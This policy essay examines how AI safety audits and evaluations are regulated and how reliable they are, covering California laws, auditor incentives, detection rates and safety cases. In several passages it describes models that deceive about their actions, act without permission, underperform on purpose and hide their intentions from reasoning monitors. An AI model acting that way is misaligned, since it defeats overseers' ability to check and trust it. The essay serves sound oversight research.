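The law addresses overclaiming by barring developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

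Suppose a developer announces that its model has no hidden goals because an audit found none, but nobody knows how often the audit catches hidden goals that exist. If other large developers rely on similar audits, the developer can argue that it followed normal practice. If researchers then show that such audits miss most hidden goals, the same statement made a year later would be much harder to defend, so validation research can make the law stricter without any change to its text.

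It may also discourage developers from doing that research. A company that has measured a detection rate of 40% can't plausibly claim it had no reason to doubt a clean result, while one that never measured the rate still might. The state could remove this incentive by requiring developers either to publish the rate or to admit that they don't know it.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The suit cites the attack on Hugging Face. As reported, the allegations concern how safely OpenAI ran its tests, not whether the tests gave accurate results.

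Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act are laws similar to SB 53, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A law that follows SB 53's approach to testing makes a developer's promises enforceable but lets the developer decide which tests are good enough.

The White House accord that six companies signed in September is weaker, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its pledges cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but they set no standard for the auditor's methods. A company could therefore keep all three and still rely on a test that misses most faults.

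### Laws on the testers

California passed two laws in September that deal with the testers. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of AI auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the state recognises as experts in assessing risk. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria.

According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks and identify suitable methods, has skilled staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

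The list doesn't require applicants to show how often their methods find a known fault. The agency could add that requirement, because the list is only a minimum and the law requires the agency to consider existing standards and best practices. The agency also has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it requires "credible methodologies". The working groups could make this phrase much more useful by defining a credible methodology as one with measured error rates on models the applicant has never seen.

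The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO. Grounds to consider include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that raises doubts about the IVO's competence. Missing a serious fault isn't a separate ground, although it might fall under competence. The state would need to know how many faults a competent auditor ordinarily misses before it could treat a missed fault as a failure.

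No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In 2025, the law firm Pillsbury described an earlier version of the bill as a "certification shield" that would have given certified developers a defence against certain liability claims. Under that version, a certificate based on a test with an unknown detection rate could have defeated a victim's claim. Under the enacted version, the victim's lawyers can ask how good the test was, which seems right while the methods are immature.

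BSA, a software industry group, objected that building such a system too early risks "prematurely privileging particular methodologies". That worry is reasonable if the law names benchmarks, since OpenAI withdrew its own recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months. But a rule requiring auditors to measure and disclose their error rates doesn't favour any method, and it would help the state notice when a method had stopped working.

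The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid interests that would impair their objectivity, and people can report misconduct to the state. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final summary mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

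| Instrument | Possible consequences | Standard for whether the tests work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal of the model | "State of the art", with validity and reproducibility in the voluntary Code of Practice |
| California SB 53 | Penalties for breaking one's own framework or making misleading statements | None. The developer chooses the tests |
| California SB 813 | An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit | Not yet. The state has until 2028 to write criteria, and could include error rates |
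| California AB 1405 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | None in the official summary, which concentrates on registration and conduct |
| White House accord | No legal consequences | None among its pledges on controls, auditors and board committees |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a proposed federal framework, describing it as a list of obligations that is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". It includes severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits among the requirements that depend on those prerequisites. California has also put later steps first to some extent. SB 53 already penalises misleading claims, but the state may not have criteria for the people who could check those claims until 2028.

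### California's November report

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a faster review in September, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its questions included whether to place verifiers inside AI companies, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. The report is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later.

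Under a California proposal, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, get sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News). The proposal is not binding unless the legislature adopts it.

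The Los Angeles Times reports that the authors want auditors to make accurate risk assessments and avoid "regulatory theater". Their division of labour makes accurate assessment harder in one respect, because if each verifier writes its own tests, two verifiers could turn the same standard into an easy test and a hard one. The state would have to compare the tests, for example through a blind trial like the OECD's with several verifiers. Unredacted findings would also help, because SB 813 lets an IVO remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it submits.

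The report also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Companies could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.

Certifying a model mainly requires knowing how many faults the test misses, while shutting one down mainly requires knowing how many alarms are false. In the earlier example of an audit that catches 70% of faults, an alarm had only a 27% chance of indicating a real fault, so an official who ordered a shutdown after every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four. An attack in progress on another company's servers is much stronger evidence, and investigators can confirm it directly. The shutdown power therefore depends less on mature evaluations than the rest of the plan does.

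Other places are considering similar schemes. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by November 1, of verification organisations and how the state might license them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, companies will have to buy audits before California has decided what makes an auditor competent.

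### How much assurance does an audit give?

The word "audit" can mean anything from two weeks of questioning a model to permanent access to a company. In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits. They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. They also want audits to cover internal use of AI, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, as well as released products.

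At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as outside evaluators do now. At AAL-2, they see more of the company's internal information and practices, so they depend less on what it chooses to tell them. The two highest levels increasingly protect against a company that tries to deceive its auditors. AAL-4 would involve continuous verification strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

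The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't think the highest levels are technically ready, but they want work to start so that those levels are available when needed. They also warn that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise or fall behind changes in the industry.

This scale is useful, but it mostly measures how far people can trust what the auditors were told and shown. If an AAL-4 auditor runs an alignment audit that catches 40% of serious faults, the auditor can be very sure that the company was honest in the audit, but will still miss 60% of those faults. Deeper access probably improves detection somewhat, as the first blind auditing game suggested. But an assurance level is not a detection rate, so a certificate should state both.

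### The dispute over certification

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, supports licensed verifiers. This account of his argument comes from a critic, the policy analyst Keller Scholl. Freedman wants elected governments to decide what outcomes are acceptable and independent organisations to determine whether a model achieves them. This would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" that belong to politics. Verifiers would also compete, which should encourage them to measure safety better. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on California's report, made a similar proposal with Jack Clark of Anthropic in 2023.

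Scholl thinks this is a serious mistake (*Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*). Political fights over vaccines continue even though the vaccines are safe, and he sees no reason why AI tests would be different.

His main argument is about financial incentives. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If an analyst at one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a competitor, so a strict agency would have lost business immediately. The agencies had government approval, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

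Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave the same way, meeting the government's minimum requirements as quickly and cheaply as they can. He also doubts that customers will demand better. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because their own property could burn, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than the customer. AI customers might even prefer a lenient verifier if it meant getting new features sooner.

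SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result only partly answers him. A verifier that fails a model still gets paid, but the developer may not hire it again. Reputation offers some protection, as Scholl accepts in the case of Arthur Andersen, whose clients left after it approved Enron's accounts. But people found out about Enron because it collapsed, whereas a rare fault that a verifier misses in an AI model may never be noticed.

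Immature tests make the problem worse even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three verifiers each independently catch 70% of faulty models. A faulty model then has a 30% chance of passing the first audit. If the developer can keep trying and publish only the pass, the chance of passing at least one of the three rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If 5% of models are faulty and each verifier wrongly fails 10% of sound ones, the chance that a model with a published pass is faulty rises from 1.7% to 3.3%. Shopping around would help the developer less if the verifiers tended to miss the same faults. A simple remedy is to require companies to register each audit before it starts and publish every result, which SB 813 doesn't do.

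Pollution audits in India provide good evidence that changing who hires the auditor can make audits more accurate. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid those auditors from a central fund and sent other people to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

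A state can assign verifiers at random and still have them compete, despite Scholl's objection that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to improve the science. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, the researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings. A state could similarly give more work to verifiers that find more planted faults and raise fewer false alarms.

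A pollution inspector can check an audit by measuring the chimney again, but nobody can remeasure an unknown fault in an AI model. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally stops them from adjusting their results to please a client, but it can't improve a test that finds too few faults. Planted faults are the nearest substitute for a second measurement, though they are limited because researchers invented them.

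Freedman's separation of facts from politics works best where the facts are easy to measure. A government could decide that a filter must block 99% of a secret set of jailbreak attempts, and a verifier could report whether it does. Whether a model has a hidden goal is much harder to measure at present. The verifier has to choose the method, decide which findings are serious and judge how much a clean result means, so it makes part of the decision about acceptable risk. Scholl is probably right that certificates for properties like this would give false assurance today, but his argument is weaker against certificates for narrow properties that a second group can check.

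### Can evaluators speak freely and see enough?

The pressure that Scholl describes already exists. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying as a result.

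An evaluator can give way to this pressure without falsifying anything, for example by describing a result more gently, leaving a doubtful finding out of the summary, or agreeing to test only the parts of a model that the company suggests. Readers of the published report cannot tell what it would have contained without the pressure.

In a September letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control. They also asked companies to admit several evaluation groups and give them the same access as internal safety staff. With several groups, a company gains less by excluding a critical one, and the groups can check each other's work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments fund the evaluators through a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The November report recommends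 that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors.

The same report proposes funding a public computing project with a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors. The surcharge would make each additional audit hour more expensive, giving companies a small reason to buy as little auditing as the law allows.

When METR assessed the risks from internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. But the companies took part voluntarily and can decline next time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits", numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides.

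Placing evaluators inside a company, as Newsom's order suggested, would give them more time and information than SecureBio had in its four days with Astra. They would also share offices and daily routines with the people they assess. Someone outside both organisations could periodically repeat part of their work to check whether familiarity has made them lenient.

Bauer-Kahan thinks that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to comply with the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both can be right, depending on what the law requires. Companies can do minimal work if they only have to produce an audit report, but this is harder if they have to report how many planted faults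 the audit found.

Evaluators with good access can use some of it to check the developer's tests as well as its models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that outside assessors can help confirm that a developer's internal tests effectively measure the relevant abilities and risks. This may be the best use of a short visit. An outside group can seldom repeat months of internal testing in a few weeks, but it can give the developer's team models with hidden faults and see what the team finds.

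### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

A valid test that finds a real danger does little good if the company ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, November 2026) examined companies' public responses to third-party evaluations. It drew 1,120 findings from 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 concerned a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

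Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. They documented some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one case involved binding action.

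This doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the dangers. A company that fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings. They may also have had good reasons not to act on some findings, because a finding can meet the criteria for significant risk and still come from a poor test.

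These cases look the same in the public record, which is a serious problem for a regulator that counts outside evaluation as a safeguard. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up. An easy first step would be to require companies to answer each significant finding within a fixed time. The company could say that it had fixed the problem, accepted the risk, or considered the test invalid, with reasons. The last answer would be particularly useful, because evaluators could then check the objection and either correct the test or publish evidence that it works.

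## How should a method that is not ready be used and reported?

Few current methods have enough evidence behind them to support a release decision, so a company that dismisses a test as invalid is often partly right. But because companies release models whether or not the tests are mature, refusing to use an immature test leaves everyone with less information.

Immature tests have also found real faults. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI could act on these findings without knowing how often its tests miss a deceptive model.

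Use can also improve the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited number of staff tried out a model for very long tasks and ran into new kinds of failure. OpenAI therefore paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access.

That episode also supports the case against early use, because OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed those failures. If the company had treated good results on those evaluations as enough to justify a wide release, customers would have run into the failures first.

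### When a weak test does more harm than good

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Declare and Justify* that evaluations can create a "false sense of security". If an evaluation finds no problems, a developer may drop a safeguard that was doing more good than the evaluation.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a serious fault, and monitoring prevents the harm in half of those cases. Without an audit, 25 models cause harm. If an audit catches 35.5% of the faults, the rate for ordinary chat on AuditBench, and developers fix whatever it catches, about 32 faulty models pass. If the developers keep the monitoring, 16 of those models cause harm. If they drop it because the audits were clean, all 32 do. The audit therefore lowers the number of models that cause harm from 25 to 16 or raises it to 32, depending on whether developers keep monitoring after a clean result.

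Outsiders can rarely see whether a clean result led a company to relax its safeguards. The best protection is to decide before the test which safeguards will stay in place whatever the result.

### Act on bad results, but don't rely on good ones

An immature method is much safer to use if a bad result can lead to action but a good one can't clear the model. OpenAI followed the first half of this rule in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. After this and the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment.

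OpenAI has a similar rule for alerts during training. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm.

This has a drawback, because most alarms may be false, as in the earlier example where only 27% were real. Such an alarm justifies a pause and an investigation, but probably not abandoning the model. The developer doesn't have to find the cause before pausing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point, that people can be justified in acting without settling on a single explanation.

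OpenAI hopes to train further models from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. If one of them passes the tests that Astra failed, the pass will be weak evidence, like a clean result from an audit already used for debugging. Keeping some tests back until the end would help.

One cancelled release also doesn't show that a company would cancel a model that customers wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

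### Why two tests may be hardly better than one

How much a second test makes up for a weak one depends on whether they miss the same faults. This matters because developers often defend a weak test by pointing out that they have several. Suppose two tests each miss 30% of faults. Together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss exactly the same faults.

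Most pairs of tests will be somewhere in between. If each test misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that escapes both is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The table uses this formula with *m* = 0.3. The last column assumes, as before, that 5% of models have a serious fault and that each test raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models, independently of the other test.

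| Correlation between misses | Faults that escape both tests | Risk left after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 30% | 1.9% |

One clean test would leave a risk of 1.7%. So at a correlation of 1, two clean results are slightly less reassuring than one, because the second test rejects some sound models but no additional faulty ones.

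Two methods that have nothing in common can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find. Suppose half of all faults are easy to find, and each method misses 5% of those and 55% of the hard ones. Each then misses 30% overall. Even if the methods are independent within each group, both miss about 15% of faults. With three such methods, all three miss about 8%, compared with 2.7% if every fault were equally hard to find.

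Developers can measure how much two methods' misses overlap by running both on the same model organisms. If each method misses about 18 of 60 planted faults and the misses are independent, about five faults would escape both. If 14 escape both, the second method is finding only four of the 18 faults that the first one missed.

These calculations assume that an alarm from either test is enough. Some systems catch a problem only if two stages both detect it. OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that read the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If each stage independently missed 30% of problems, the system would miss 51%.

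OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including alignment, monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computer environments), and says that others help if one fails. This design is good, but some layers can fail together. A model whose written reasoning hides its intentions could pass alignment tests and also get past a monitor that reads this reasoning. Cutting off a model's internet access protects against more of these cases, since it doesn't depend on knowing what the model intends. But OpenAI uses its strongest models to look for holes in the sandboxes. If those models held back, the company could overestimate its containment for the same reason it overestimated their alignment.

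### How large a safety margin?

A safety margin means acting well before the point where the developer expects danger. The margin has to cover measurement errors and any progress before the next test.

Suppose a developer thinks that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggested that systematic error could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 17 hours might really be 40. If horizons double every four months and the developer tests every four months, the horizon could also double between tests, so the developer should halve the 17 hours and act at about nine. Poor elicitation would be a reason to act even earlier.

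Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can justify such a margin at present. Developers usually test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for the next round of tests to catch them, but a model might gain both at about the same time. The nine-hour limit has the same weakness, because it depends on steady progress and a correct guess about where the danger starts. Acting at nine hours is better than acting at 40, but it doesn't guarantee a warning.

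### What Anthropic says its tests can settle

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to set fixed levels of model ability at which the company would introduce stricter safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy in February, it said that these levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation can't yet provide "dispositive answers".

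Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

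Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as it later did with Opus 5, but admits the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. A company can therefore take precautions based on an immature test and still fail to persuade others to act.

Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong case for safety instead. It recognises that developers may disagree about what a good case is, and thinks third parties should probably judge the cases.

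Anthropic is right not to treat a fixed score as decisive, but it could still name a provisional threshold and explain publicly each time it departs from that threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy is no longer current, since version 3.4 took effect in July.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. They distinguish between people misusing a model and a model causing harm by itself.

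| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every important way the model could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable with expert help, though difficult for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people don't |
| A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task | Perhaps justifiable, if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how to justify it, because the model may find another way |
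| Testers brought out the model's full ability | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify it, because the model may underperform on purpose |

They think developers should probably run evaluations even when they can't justify these assumptions, but shouldn't use the results to argue that a model is safe. That is a good rule for every method that isn't ready.

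They also say that regulation should halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, this could stop a great deal of work on advanced models. The weakness of the tests isn't enough to decide whether that work should stop, because the decision also depends on how dangerous the models are likely to be and how well other safeguards work.

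A list of assumptions can also become a formality. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a completed checklist can't establish that the evidence supports the claim. It proposes a "Validity Case" with three duties: substantiate the claim, limit reliance to what the evidence supports, and let others challenge and correct the claim. The duty to allow challenges matters most when the list is badly done, because outsiders can object to particular assumptions.

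### A reporting standard, and how developers measured up

The most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capability tests is probably STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers question sets about chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria ask, for example, whether the developer states:

- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were active
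- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the score is
- how well people do on the same questions
- what results would have changed its conclusion
- how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release, and who disagreed.

If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement.

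STREAM grades the report rather than the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well. Its checklist has no item on how often the test misses a dangerous model. It would need one before readers could use it to interpret a model's low score on the test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three reports missed the same seven criteria entirely. None included example questions, a full account of elicitation or a description of concrete results that would have changed its conclusions.

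Leaving details out of a report can hide a real change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models, so readers of the report would have missed the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, but OpenAI could still have explained how its choice of format might affect the scores.

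The reviewers added the human scores missing from the Gemini report and found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, though, the experts had taken a harder format than the model.

These reports came out before STREAM existed, so the review doesn't show whether developers follow it now. The reviewers had helped write the standard. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, so typical reports were probably worse. The reviewers thought reporting was improving over time. Someone should repeat the review on reports from 2026.

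### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aircraft.

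According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposal requires someone from another team to write a dissent identifying weaknesses in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to reply. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem invalidates it. Developers would also track how often a model recognises tests and set limits that block the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

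These are sensible rules, particularly those on dissent and planning for a pause. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because otherwise good containment could make a badly aligned model look harmless. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

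A safety case shows which parts of the safety argument depend on each test, though it doesn't make the evidence stronger. A reviewer can therefore remove the least validated test and see whether the argument still works. If it doesn't, the developer is relying on a method that isn't ready.

OpenAI has since proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. It would base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI publishes. A model could therefore become dangerous without reaching the level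 at which its developer has to show adequate safeguards.

### Rewriting an overclaim

"Testing showed that the model is safe" doesn't say which model, what the testers looked for or how likely they were to find it. With invented details, a developer could write this instead:

> Between November 2 and 13, 2026, auditors used version 3 of our automated audit to test whether Model A 4.1 deliberately inserts hidden flaws into code. They found no sign that it does in 2,300 simulated programming sessions run without the product's safety filters. In blind trials, the same audit detected this behavior in 42 of 60 models trained to do it (70%, 95% interval 57–80%).

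This is much less impressive, but readers can judge how far to rely on it. They can see that the audit misses about three in ten planted faults of this kind and may miss more of the faults that arise by accident. They can also see that it didn't check whether the model would help with weapons, and that the result may not apply to version 4.2. If the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, the developer should also report how often.

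A newspaper will still shorten the sentence, so the developer should offer a short version that keeps the most important number, the detection rate: "An audit that catches about 70% of planted coding sabotage found none in Model A 4.1." If nobody has measured that rate, the developer should write, "We found no sign of sabotage, but we don't know how often this audit would find it."
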